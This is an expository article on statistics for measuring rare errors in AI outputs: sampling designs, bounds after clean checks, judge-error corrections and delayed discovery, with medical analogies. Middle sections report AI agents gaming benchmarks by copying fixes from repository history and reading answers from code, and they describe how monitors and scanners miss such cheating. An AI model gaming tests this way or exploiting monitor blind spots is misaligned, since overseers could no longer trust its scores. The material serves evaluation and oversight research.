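Because this monitor catches exactly half of the errors, the best split for estimating the error rate is also the best for estimating the monitor's sensitivity. Moving from the earlier split to Neyman's would cut the standard error of the sensitivity estimate from about 14 percentage points to 7.

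Neyman's split depends on the error rates that the checks are supposed to measure, but a rough guess is often good enough. If the company guessed that 1% of unflagged answers were wrong, when 3.3% actually were, it would check about 200 flagged and 390 unflagged answers, and the standard error would still be only 0.88 points. But if it trusted the monitor so much that it guessed 0.1%, the standard error would be larger than with a simple random sample. A company that isn't sure can start with a small random sample from each group and use the results to divide up the remaining checks.

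### What unequal chances have gained in practice

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine two of these designs. They divide a model's outputs into groups, give each group checks in proportion to its size, and pick outputs within each group with unequal chances. They don't use Neyman's split, because learning how much outcomes vary in each group would take many labels.

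Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, who work at Amazon, tested the designs on classification models whose errors they already knew. For each design, the table shows how many randomly chosen checks one of its checks was worth.

| Task | Error rate | Checks | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.0% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Breast tumors | 2.5% | 50 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
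| A smaller set of digits | 3.8% | 80 | Not listed | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Proprietary data | 0.4% | 500 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Proprietary data | 0.4% | 2,500 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.5 |

Most of the gain on MNIST came from importance sampling, because the model's own scores were a good guide to its mistakes. On the breast tumor data the scores were a poor guide, and importance sampling did slightly worse than random sampling. Adding stratification made up for this. The combined design wasn't the best on the smaller set of digits, and the two results for 2,500 proprietary cases are too uncertain to rank.

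These gains may be somewhat optimistic. The researchers tried many ways of grouping the cases and setting each case's chance of being checked, and the main results show a representative selection. A company with no labels couldn't know in advance which would work. If it can label outputs in several rounds, it can adjust the chances as it learns. On MNIST, an adaptive version of importance sampling that did this beat the combined design. Each check was worth 10 random ones at 100 checks and 13 at 1,400.

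Pinterest has used unequal chances every day for more than a year to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system. The company wants the share of *views* that go to such content, so a post with a million views counts a million times as much as a post with one. Each post's chance in a single draw is proportional to:

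Views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant keeps every post's chance of being sampled above zero, even when the safety models detect no risk. A post too new to have a score gets a typical one, such as the day's median. To estimate the share, Pinterest divides each sampled post's views by its chance of being sampled, adds up the results for the posts that break the rules, and divides that total by the total for all sampled posts. The variance depends on how much the posts' weighted contributions differ, so a few posts with many views and small chances of being sampled can make a day's estimate very uncertain.

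In three policy areas, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone, but that doesn't make the estimate 6 to 11 times as precise. Pinterest keeps its violation rates confidential, so Dobi and colleagues used a simulation to show the effect on precision. With 0.5% of posts breaking the rules and 10,000 draws, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Sampling by views alone would have needed about 3.4 times as many labels to match that precision.

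Relying more heavily on the score helped only up to a point. When the simulation used the square of the score, the interval narrowed by about another 15%. With the fourth power, it was nearly three times as wide as with the plain score, because the few violations with low scores had very large weights.

The simulation also tested what happens when the risk score gets worse, as it might when people start posting a new kind of harmful content. The intervals became up to 63% wider, but the estimates stayed right on average. This is a big advantage over counting the posts that safety models flag, because a worse model would make violations seem to decline. The intervals don't account for mistakes by the language model that labels the sampled posts.

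### When the checks find no errors

A company might want to show that fewer than one answer in 10,000 contains a dangerous mistake. If the true rate is *p*, the probability that *n* random checks find no dangerous mistakes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This drops to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, which is therefore the 95% upper limit on the error rate after *n* clean checks. If all 590 checks came back clean, the rate could still be one in 200. The company would need about 30,000 clean checks to rule out a rate above one in 10,000 at the same confidence level.

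Drug researchers call this the rule of three and use it when nobody in a trial had a particular side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators also want companies to use it for side effects that doctors report only after a drug goes on sale. They advise against calculating the frequency from those voluntary reports. If nobody had the side effect in trials with 3,000 patients, the rule gives an upper limit of one in 1,000. This can make a very rare side effect look common, because the limit depends on the size of the trials and the true rate may be far below it.

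*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, adds that anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects were seen" should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same question applies to checks of AI answers. If reviewers notice only half of the dangerous mistakes in the answers they read, the upper limit on the rate of such mistakes after *n* clean checks is 6 ÷ *n* instead of 3 ÷ *n*, and the company needs 60,000 checks instead of 30,000.

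Even a system that meets the target may fail this test. If one answer in 30,000 is dangerous, a third of the allowed rate, 30,000 checks still have a 63% chance of finding at least one dangerous answer. If they find exactly one, the upper limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, and the company needs about 17,000 more checks without finding another dangerous answer. To have a 90% chance of passing the first time, the system could give a dangerous answer only about once in 285,000.

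### The cost of checking a model's confidence

If the answers a model gave with 95% confidence were right 95% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels, a company could calculate the error rate from the model's confidence. But someone first has to confirm that confidence and accuracy match, a problem Wang studies in *The Verification Tax*. This requires measuring the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy and is different from the error rate.

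Wang proves, up to constant factors, how accurately any method can measure it. In these formulas, ε is the model's error rate, *m* is the number of labeled answers, and *L* limits how sharply the gap can change as confidence rises.

Typical error with randomly chosen answers: (*L* × ε ÷ *m*)^(1/3)

Typical error when the auditor chooses which confidence levels to test: √(ε ÷ *m*)

In the second case, the auditor uses half the labels to find where the model is overconfident or underconfident and the other half to measure by how much. The result is about as precise as an ordinary estimate of the error rate from the same number of labels. When Wang simulated this with 2,000 labels on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the typical error was below one percentage point for all three language models.

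The next table shows roughly how many labels it takes to measure the calibration error to within the size of the error rate, if *L* is 1.

| Model's error rate | Auditor chooses confidence levels | Randomly chosen answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The middle column is also roughly the minimum number of checks needed to detect a calibration error of that size at all. The "tax" is that each tenfold improvement in the model multiplies the number of checks an audit needs by 10 or 100.

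But the number of labels needed grows only because the precision target in the table is stricter for better models. To measure the calibration error to within one percentage point, an auditor needs about 100,000 random labels for a model with a 10% error rate and only 1,000 for a model with a 0.1% error rate. Wang's claim that better models are harder to audit therefore applies only if the tolerable error shrinks along with the error rate. For dangerous mistakes it often does, since a company that grows from a million users to a billion may want to keep the number of accidents the same.

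The proofs assume that the gap between confidence and accuracy changes smoothly, and the lower limit for random labels also requires many of the model's confidence scores to lie close to its average accuracy. Wang's upper and lower limits differ by a logarithmic factor. Because the formulas leave out constants, they show how the number of labels needed grows but can't give an exact threshold for a particular test.

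Wang nevertheless uses the first formula as a threshold, and concludes that 77% of the differences between three models on MMLU's individual subjects are noise. These are differences in accuracy, which is easier to measure than calibration. In professional law, with 1,534 questions, the best model led the others by 4 points. Wang counts this lead as noise because it is below the calibration threshold of 17.5 points. The paper's formula for accuracy gives a threshold of about 2.3 points, so the lead may well be real.

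Another theorem shows that auditing a chain of steps can require exponentially more checks as the chain gets longer. With *L* equal to 2, ten steps would require about 1,000 times as many checks as one. This is a worst case, and it too applies to calibration. A company that only wants to know how often an agent's final answer is wrong needs the same number of random checks whether the agent took one step or a hundred.

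Wang also proves that no method can guarantee a good estimate of calibration without true labels, even if it uses another AI as a judge. A judge with knowledge of the subject may still do well in practice.

### Measuring what a monitor misses

A company that knows its monitor's sensitivity can measure rare errors with far fewer checks. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of a million answers, and reviewers find that 40 of the 1,000 are dangerous. If the monitor catches at least half of all dangerous answers, the million answers include at most about 80 dangerous ones, a rate below one in 10,000. This takes 1,000 checks instead of 30,000, but it is difficult to show that the monitor catches at least half.

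*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, July 2026) shows how hard this can be. It describes monitors, called scanners, that read the transcript of an AI agent's attempt at a task and look for signs that the test is flawed. In one task, the agent was supposed to run three programs and report the labels on the final graph, but it could simply read the labels in the code that drew the graph.

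The researchers first calculated how many transcripts people would have to read to answer three questions. Ruling out a flaw rate above 5% would take about 75 transcripts with no flaws found, based on the rule of three and assuming that reviewers notice 80% of flaws. Estimating how common a flaw is to within about 5 points would take about 200, provided the flaw affects fewer than a tenth of transcripts. Measuring a scanner's sensitivity to within 10 points would take about 100 transcripts with confirmed flaws, which means reading about 1,000 at random if a tenth of transcripts have a flaw.

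They didn't want to read that many, so for each test they aimed to review a sample of 25 transcripts that the scanner had flagged and 25 that it hadn't. They weighted the results to account for each transcript's chance of selection. The table shows the results for scanners that used the language model GPT-5.4.

| Flaw | Caught | Missed | Apparent sensitivity | Weighted sensitivity (95% interval) |
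|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can find the answer | 52 | 10 | 84% | 70% (58–84%) |
| Unclear answer format | 14 | 6 | 70% | 25% (13–51%) |
| Agent can guess the answer | 18 | 1 | 95% | 93% (80–100%) |
| Tools don't work | 9 | 1 | 90% | 74% (42–100%) |

The scanner for unclear answer formats seemed to catch 14 of 20 flaws, but weighting lowered the estimate to about a quarter of flaws. Reviewers had read a much smaller share of the transcripts without flags, so each miss counted for more than each catch. To lower the estimate that far, each miss must have counted about seven times as much.

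None of the four scanners came close to the target of 100 confirmed flaws. As in Cronin and Vickers's screening simulation, the uncertainty comes mainly from the misses. For two of the flaws, the reviewers found only one miss.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking a scanner on a stratified sample that includes cases it didn't flag. When the behavior is very rare, the paper suggests first running a broader scanner, such as one that finds every use of the internet, and then having people look through those cases for cheating. This makes examples easier to find. But the resulting sensitivity estimate applies only to cheating that the broader scanner can detect, unless someone also samples the transcripts that scanner didn't flag.

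### Finding unknown kinds of failure

All of these designs depend on reviewers recognizing errors when they see them, and most also need a score or flag designed to catch certain errors. A monitor may give a new kind of misbehavior a low score because it wasn't designed to detect that kind.

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a coding test in which agents have to fix a known bug. Some agents looked through the project's saved history, found the correct fix and copied it. When the researchers showed this action to Claude Opus 4.6, the model called it "a routine investigation step." It identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit.

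Hodoscope, the tool they built, compares groups of agents and shows people what one group does unusually often. It works in several steps.

1. It splits each agent's work into single actions, such as opening a file or running a command.
2. A language model summarizes each action in general terms, leaving out the names of files and projects, so that similar actions in different projects look alike.
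3. The tool places the summaries on a map where similar actions are close together.
4. It highlights areas where one group has many more actions than the others, and suggests an order for reviewing them.
5. A person reads the highlighted actions and decides whether anything is wrong.

The comparison can be between different models on the same test or the same model on different tests. On Commit0, a test where agents have to rewrite deleted code, the map showed that one model, MiniMax-M2.5, was unusually likely to search the project's history, which still contained the deleted code. After the test's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50% to 19%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

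Zhong and colleagues then measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before finding the first clear case of misbehavior.

| Test | With Hodoscope | In random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench, whose tasks can be passed only by cheating | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench, the bug-fixing test | 3 | 29 |

That makes Hodoscope 6 to 23 times as fast as reading at random, at least for these three problems. The researchers already knew what the misbehavior looked like, so they could define a "clear case" with simple rules. They also had a suitable group for comparison. If every model cheats in the same way, no group stands out and the advantage shrinks. A behavior that appears in only one or two transcripts may not form a visible cluster.

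Hodoscope shows reviewers actions because they are unusual for the rest of the agents. It doesn't give each action a known chance of being selected, which weighting requires, so it doesn't estimate how common a behavior is. Once people have found a new kind of failure, they can describe it precisely and look for it in a random sample, or add it to a monitor's instructions and measure how often the monitor misses it.

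The second option needs testing too. Zhong and colleagues gave several monitors six examples of cheating that they had found with Hodoscope. The examples helped two older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, tell cheating from honest work. But GPT-5.4-mini, which had been the best monitor without the examples, got worse. At a setting where it wrongly flagged 5% of honest attempts, it caught 58% of the cheating, down from 86%, possibly because it focused on the kinds of cheating in the examples and missed others.

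## When the check itself can be wrong

Most of the calculations so far assume that the check is correct and that any error a pathologist or reviewer finds is real. But pathologists, reviewers and AI judges all make mistakes. When real errors are rare, mistakes in checking can easily outnumber them.

### What autopsies leave uncertain

Autopsies are the standard for judging doctors' diagnoses, but few researchers have measured how accurate autopsies are. AHRQ reports that the main diagnosis remains uncertain after 1% to 5% of technically adequate autopsies, and after up to 40% in some groups. The studies that Shojania and colleagues collected show how much this rate depends on the patients.

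| Patients | Autopsies | Still uncertain afterward |
|---|---|---|
| General patients, Holstebro, Denmark, 1974 | 266 | 0.4% |
| General patients, Huddinge, Sweden, 1970s and 1980s | 3,042 | 2.4% |
| General patients, 248 US pathology departments, 1993 | 1,330 | 5.2% |
| Medical patients, Leiden, the Netherlands, 1984 | 133 | 9% |
| Heart surgery patients, Baltimore, 1985–95 | 147 | 25% |
| Fetal deaths, Denver, 1981–83 | 64 | 46% |

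The 9% from Leiden is more than twice the 4% error rate for diagnoses that doctors there called certain, so the 4% could depend heavily on how the researchers counted the unresolved cases. Leaving those cases out doesn't solve the problem, because a death that baffles the pathologist may well have baffled the doctors too.

Wrong autopsy results usually go unnoticed, unlike uncertain ones. AHRQ found only one small study of errors or disagreements in interpreting autopsies. It found no proper study of whether graders agree on what counts as an important diagnostic error. In research on similar judgments about medical care, agreement between reviewers was fair to moderate at best.

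### A few wrong labels

If a reviewer mislabels 3% of the right answers and 3% of the wrong ones, the effect on the estimated error rate depends on how many answers are wrong.

| True error rate | Error rate the reviewer reports | Reported errors that are not errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31.2% | 7% |
| 10% | 12.4% | 22% |
| 2% | 4.9% | 60% |
| 0.2% | 3.2% | 94% |

If developers cut the true error rate from 2% to 0.2%, a tenfold improvement, the reported rate would fall only from 4.9% to 3.2%.

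A reviewer's mistakes also make a good monitor look bad. At a true error rate of 2%, 1,000 answers include 20 wrong ones. The reviewer labels about 49 answers as wrong, but 29 of those are actually right. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of real errors and flags 5% of right answers. If its mistakes are independent of the reviewer's, it would flag only about 17 of the 49, and its measured sensitivity would be 35%.

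### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An analyst who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can correct for it. The outputs that a judge flags as wrong are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

Share flagged = true error rate × sensitivity + (1 − true error rate) × (1 − specificity)

In 1978 Rogan and Gladen solved this equation for the true rate, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

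True error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 5% of outputs, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. The true error rate is then 0.02 ÷ 0.77, or 2.6%. If the specificity is instead 95%, the estimate is zero, because a judge that flags 5% of correct outputs would flag 5% of all outputs even if none were wrong.

| Judge's specificity | Estimated error rate |
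|---|---|
| 99% | 5.1% |
| 98% | 3.8% |
| 97% | 2.6% |
| 96% | 1.3% |
| 95% | 0% |
| 94% | −1.4%, which is impossible |

The judge's sensitivity matters much less here. If it caught 60% of errors instead of 80%, the estimate would rise only from 2.6% to 3.5%.

The analyst therefore needs a precise estimate of the judge's false-alarm rate. If reviewers test the judge on 200 correct answers and it wrongly flags 6, its false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. The true error rate could then be between zero and about 5%. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point would take about 4,500 correct answers.

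Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend this correction for AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and give a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge. They tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. The intervals contained the model's true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

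### Why false alarms matter most when errors are rare

Dobi and colleagues also analyze how the language model's labeling mistakes affect Pinterest's estimates. The table uses one of their examples, a model that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable posts.

| True violation rate | Measured rate | Measured relative to true |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 9% too low |
| 1% | 1.0% | About right |
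| 0.1% | 0.19% | 90% too high |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 11 times too high |

Missing 10% of violations can lower the measured rate by at most a tenth. When violations are rare, false alarms can raise it by much more, because they come from the far larger number of acceptable posts. If the true rate is 0.1%, about half of the posts the model flags are acceptable.

A change in the model can also look like a change in what users post. If an update raised the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the measured rate would rise from 0.19% to 0.29%, even if the posts stayed the same.

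Pinterest writes the model's instructions mainly to avoid false alarms, and treats sudden rises in the measured rate as suspect until someone has investigated them. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction only when the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the model's bias is close to the smallest change the company wants to detect. People estimate how often the model is wrong by reviewing posts drawn the same way as the main sample. A more convenient set could give the wrong estimate if, for example, the model made more mistakes on widely viewed posts.

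### Using one correction for two models

The denominator in the Rogan–Gladen formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Because the formula divides by *J*, a *J* of 0.1 multiplies any error in the numerator by ten.

Developers comparing two models can rank them wrongly if they measure the judge's accuracy on one model and use the result for both. Suppose reviewers find that a judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97% on model A, whose true error rate is 2.6%. Model B has a lower error rate, 2%, but its style leads the judge to flag 6% of its right answers instead of 3%. The judge therefore flags about 7.5% of B's answers. Correcting that figure with the judge's accuracy on A gives B an estimated error rate of 5.8%, more than twice A's.

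Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal in real data. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, one judge had a *J* of 0.38 for answers from the model Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B, too low to rule out chance. When Fiedler used the same correction for both models on that subject, one comparison ranked the more accurate model below the other with high confidence. In simulations, when *J* differed enough between models, the corrected comparison was worse than the raw one.

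Fiedler recommends reporting *J* separately for each model. Developers then need some human labels for every model, so they save less labeling work than they would with a shared correction.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, avoids estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. Here is how it would work with 10,000 answers and the same judge.

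1. The judge labels all 10,000 answers and flags 500, or 5%.
2. People label 500 answers chosen at random from the 10,000, and find that 13 are wrong.
3. The analyst looks up what the judge said about those 500. It flagged 25, of which 10 were wrong and 15 were right, and it missed the other 3 wrong answers.
4. The judge counted 25 errors where people counted 13. That is 12 too many in 500 answers, or 2.4 percentage points.
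5. The analyst subtracts 2.4 points from the judge's 5%, which gives an error rate of 2.6%.

Estimated error rate = judge's rate among all answers − average of (judge's label − human label) among the answers that people labeled

A label is 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "right". The estimate is right on average no matter how bad the judge is, as long as the 500 answers are a random sample and people label them correctly.

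But it isn't always an improvement on ignoring the judge. These are the approximate standard errors in this example.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| The 500 human labels alone | 0.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, using the same 500 labels | 1.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 0.6 points |

Both the Rogan–Gladen correction and the basic form of prediction-powered inference are less precise than the human labels alone. The judge's false alarms outnumber the real errors, so they add more noise than its correct flags remove. The tuned version solves this by giving the judge less influence:

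Estimated error rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate among all answers − judge's rate in the sample)

With λ at 0, the judge has no effect, and with λ at 1, this is the basic method. The best value here is about 0.4, which makes the 500 human labels as informative as about 730 would be without the judge. If half of the answers were wrong, the same judge would make the 500 labels as informative as nearly 1,300.

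Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. They also proved that for right-or-wrong labels, no method can do better than the tuned version with the best λ unless it uses more information or stronger assumptions. The tuned version in effect estimates the error rate separately for flagged and unflagged answers, much like the stratified estimates described earlier.

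Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a better estimate than using the same human labels on a random sample. Their formula implies that a judge that is right 95% of the time, on both right and wrong answers, helps only if the true error rate is between about 6% and 94%. At 99% accuracy, it helps only if the error rate is above about 1%. Below 85% accuracy, it never helps. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. For rare errors, a judge may be more useful for deciding which answers people should read than for replacing their labels.

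### If the labeled answers are not random

Suppose people label 1,000 answers that users complained about instead of a random sample, and 300 are wrong. The judge catches 240 of the wrong answers and wrongly flags 21 of the right ones, so its sensitivity and specificity are still 80% and 97%. It flags 261 answers in total, but people found 300 wrong, so it seems to undercount by 3.9 percentage points. Prediction-powered inference adds this difference to the judge's 5% and estimates an error rate of 8.9%, although the true rate is 2.6%.

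The judge overcounts errors when they are rare and undercounts them when they are common. A correction calculated from answers with a 30% error rate can't be used for answers with a 2.6% error rate, even if the judge works the same way on both.

Rogan–Gladen still gives 2.6% here, because it uses only the sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. Developers often collect human labels once and keep using them as the answers change.

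But the judge may not be equally accurate on both sets of answers. It may be more likely to wrongly flag correct answers that users complained about. If it flagged 5% of these instead of 3%, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the error rate among all answers would be zero. A random sample protects against both problems without any assumption about how the judge behaves.

### Causes of death from interviews

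Public health researchers often rely on a fallible check because nothing better is available. In low-income countries, officials register fewer than half of all deaths, and only 8% of the registered deaths have a recorded cause. Researchers therefore use verbal autopsies, in which interviewers ask relatives about the person's symptoms and final illness, and a doctor or a computer program infers the cause of death.

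*Comparison of verbal autopsy using a large language model* (Carshon-Marsh, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested such inferences against tissue samples for 3,129 stillbirths and deaths of children under five in Ethiopia, Kenya, Mali, Mozambique, Sierra Leone and South Africa. After each death, staff took blood, other fluids and small needle samples from the major organs. A panel of experts then determined the cause from the laboratory results, medical records and family interview.

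The researchers gave GPT-4o a short text about each death and asked it for the underlying cause. They didn't have the families' accounts, so they generated the texts from answers to a standard questionnaire and added any positive test results for malaria, HIV or tuberculosis. They compared GPT-4o with InSilicoVA and InterVA-5, two statistical programs that infer the cause from the questionnaire.

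The table shows how often each method agreed with the panel, for children who died between the ages of one month and five years.

| Cause according to the panel | GPT-4o | InSilicoVA | InterVA-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 46% | 30% | 23% |
| HIV/AIDS | 56% | 26% | 25% |
| Diarrheal disease | 57% | 53% | 52% |
| Pneumonia | 17% | 56% | 23% |

GPT-4o did best on malaria and HIV but missed five of six pneumonia deaths and labeled a fifth of them as malaria. It recognized only 15% of deaths from infections that had spread through the body.

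A count can be much more accurate than the individual labels. GPT-4o correctly identified 60 of the 130 malaria deaths, and 37% of its malaria labels were right, so it must have attributed about 160 deaths to malaria. That total is only about a quarter too high, because about 100 false alarms offset the 70 malaria deaths it missed. In a region with less malaria, false alarms would outnumber misses by more, and the total would be further off.

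In principle, the Rogan–Gladen correction could adjust for this. Carshon-Marsh and colleagues report a specificity of 97% for malaria, but this fits their other figures only if it covers all 3,129 deaths. Most of those were stillbirths and newborns, none of whom died of malaria. If all the false alarms were among the 862 older children, the specificity in that group was only about 86%. *J* would then be 0.32, and a one-percentage-point error in the share of deaths labeled as malaria would become a three-point error in the corrected share.

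To correct for several causes at once, an analyst needs to know how often each true cause receives each label. Chen and colleagues note that medical researchers already use measurement-error models of this kind to estimate how common different causes of death are. The correction works only if the labels are about as accurate for the new deaths as for those with tissue samples. That is a big assumption here, because verbal autopsies are mainly for people who die at home, and earlier reports from the same network found that only 12% to 13% of the sampled deaths happened outside a health facility.

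The expert panel isn't a perfect standard either. It also read the family interviews, which may have made the methods look more accurate than they were. In earlier studies, needle samples gave the same diagnosis as a full autopsy in 68% to 90% of cases.

A method's score can depend heavily on the standard it is compared with. In a study from Sierra Leone, *Computer assisted verbal autopsy*, Wen, Assalif and colleagues (2025) compared diagnoses from five methods with those of doctors who had read the same interviews. On a scale where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no better than chance, GPT-5 scored 0.71, while InSilicoVA and InterVA-5 each scored 0.44. Against the tissue-based diagnoses in the six-country study, those two programs each scored 0.02, and GPT-4o scored 0.10.

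The studies covered different patients and grouped causes differently, so the gap doesn't measure how often the doctors were wrong. Wen and colleagues also used only the 6,939 deaths, out of 11,920, for which two doctors had independently chosen similar causes, so their comparison left out many of the hardest cases. For children, the doctors agreed on 85% of malaria deaths but only 31% of pneumonia deaths.

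### People who miss rare errors

All of these corrections assume the human labels are correct. If the labelers make mistakes, the corrected figure is an estimate of the error rate they would have found by labeling every output, which may differ from the real one.

People are especially likely to miss things they rarely see. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on this with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for prizes by labeling medical images. The users had to spot blast cells, which can be a sign of leukemia, in pictures of white blood cells.

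Blast cells appeared in 20% of the images the researchers wanted labeled. The researchers mixed in other images with known answers, and after each of these, users learned whether they had been right. Blast cells appeared in 20% of these feedback images for half the groups and in 50% for the other half. Some groups answered yes or no, while others gave a probability.

When blast cells made up 20% of the feedback, individual users missed about 35% to 40% of the blast cells and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the other cells. When blast cells made up 50%, users missed fewer of them but wrongly flagged more of the other cells. The images they labeled for the researchers were the same in both cases, so the feedback alone changed how readily they called a cell a blast cell.

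Combining several people's answers helped, but not enough. When nine people answered yes or no, and blast cells made up 20% of the feedback, the majority vote still missed 28% of blast cells. An image-recognition model trained on these labels missed 24%, so much of the human error carried over to the AI.

Adding more people can even make things worse. In an earlier experiment with students, where only 10% of the images showed blast cells, individuals missed 51% of the blast cells and majorities of seven missed more. Although voting removes mistakes that people make independently, it reinforces a mistake that most of them make. If each person has a 60% chance of missing a particular cell, a majority of seven will miss it 71% of the time.

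The most effective remedy used the images with known answers to correct the group's probabilities. The researchers first adjusted each person's probabilities and averaged them in groups of nine. These averages were too low. About three-quarters of the images that received between 29% and 43% showed blast cells. The researchers then adjusted the averages with a formula, choosing its parameters α and β to fit the known answers.

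log odds after correction = α × (log odds before correction) + β

This lowered the share of missed blast cells to about 9%, with only about 3% false alarms. Adjusting each person's answers without also adjusting the average had made things worse, and individuals then missed nearly 60% of the blast cells.

Reviewers who check a good AI system are in a similar position, because almost everything they read is right. A company can mix in answers it knows are wrong, to measure how many its reviewers miss and to keep them alert.

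In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested experts on a harder task. Specialists with PhD-level training checked claims in AI-written research reports on their own subjects. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among these, including 120 they had altered to make them false or unsupported. The specialists judged 60.8% of the 143 correctly.

The 39% error rate is a better measure of how well the experts spotted planted errors than of how often experts are wrong about ordinary claims. Most of the test claims were false, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. We don't know how the experts' mistakes were divided between true and altered claims, but we can calculate that they caught between 53% and 73% of the altered ones.

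The experts did much better when they reviewed an AI's work. An AI checker examined each claim, and when it disagreed with the expert, it had to present evidence. The expert then decided which side had the better case. After three rounds with increasingly strong AI checkers, the experts' accuracy was 90.9%. These rounds took about a third of the total expert time.

### Errors that the AI and its judge share

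Reviewing disagreements can't correct a mistake that both sides make. Huang and colleagues' first-round results, converted here to numbers of claims, show this.

| Expert at first | AI checker | Claims | Expert right after the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The experts accepted most of the AI's good corrections and rejected most of its bad ones, but they fixed none of the 16 claims that both they and the AI had got wrong.

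Shared errors are a particular concern when one language model judges another. The two may have learned the same false claim from similar training data, or they may be the same model. Suppose a judge agrees with an AI on 95% of its answers and wrongly flags 3% of the correct ones. If the judge catches 80% of the AI's errors, 2.6% of the answers are wrong, but if it makes most of the same errors and catches only 20%, about 12% are wrong.

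More judges help only if they make different mistakes. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues compared majority votes with a single human reviewer. In one policy area, a majority of three people caught 3.3 percentage points more violations than the reviewer, while a majority of three AI models caught 5 points fewer. Two of the models each missed considerably more than the reviewer. The third missed fewer, but it was outvoted when they both missed a violation.

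Finding shared errors requires a source of truth that doesn't depend on either the AI or the judge, such as a laboratory test, an experiment or a planted mistake. A different checker can also help. By the end of Huang and colleagues' study, only 13 of the 143 claims were still wrong, so the stronger AI checkers in later rounds must have led the experts to correct at least 3 of the 16 shared errors. But the researchers could count those 16 only because they already knew the answers. Anyone else would have been unable to tell them apart from the 64 claims that the expert and the AI had both got right.

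## When the truth arrives late

A company can underestimate its error rate by counting too soon, even if people eventually find every error. People have had less time to find the mistakes in recent outputs, so the newest system tends to look best.

Suppose two versions of an AI each get 10% of their answers wrong, and users discover half of the remaining errors every six months. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each version gave all its answers on the day it was released.

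Share of errors discovered = 1 − 0.5^(months since release ÷ 6)

Corrected error rate = apparent error rate ÷ share of errors discovered

| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Time since release | 12 months | 3 months |
| Share of errors discovered | 75% | 29% |
| Apparent error rate | 7.5% | 2.9% |
| Corrected error rate | 10% | 10% |

Without the correction, the newer version seems to make fewer than half as many mistakes as the older one. If the versions had given their answers at a steady pace, the apparent rates would be even lower, at 4.6% and 1.5%, because many answers would be newer than the version that gave them. The analyst would then have to correct for the age of each answer.

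The correction also magnifies random variation. If each version gave 1,000 answers, the newer one would have only about 29 known errors. Its corrected rate could range from about 7% to 14%, compared with about 8% to 12% for the older version.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows the 29% in advance. The company has to estimate it from an older system that people have used for longer, and that system's errors may have been easier to notice. This is likely if developers fix the mistakes that users complain about, since the subtler ones remain. Suppose it takes 12 months, not six, for half of the newer version's errors to surface. After three months, users have found only 16% of them, so the apparent error rate is 1.6% and the "corrected" rate is 5.4%. Even if the newer version got 15% of its answers wrong, its "corrected" rate of 8.1% would still make it look better than the older one.

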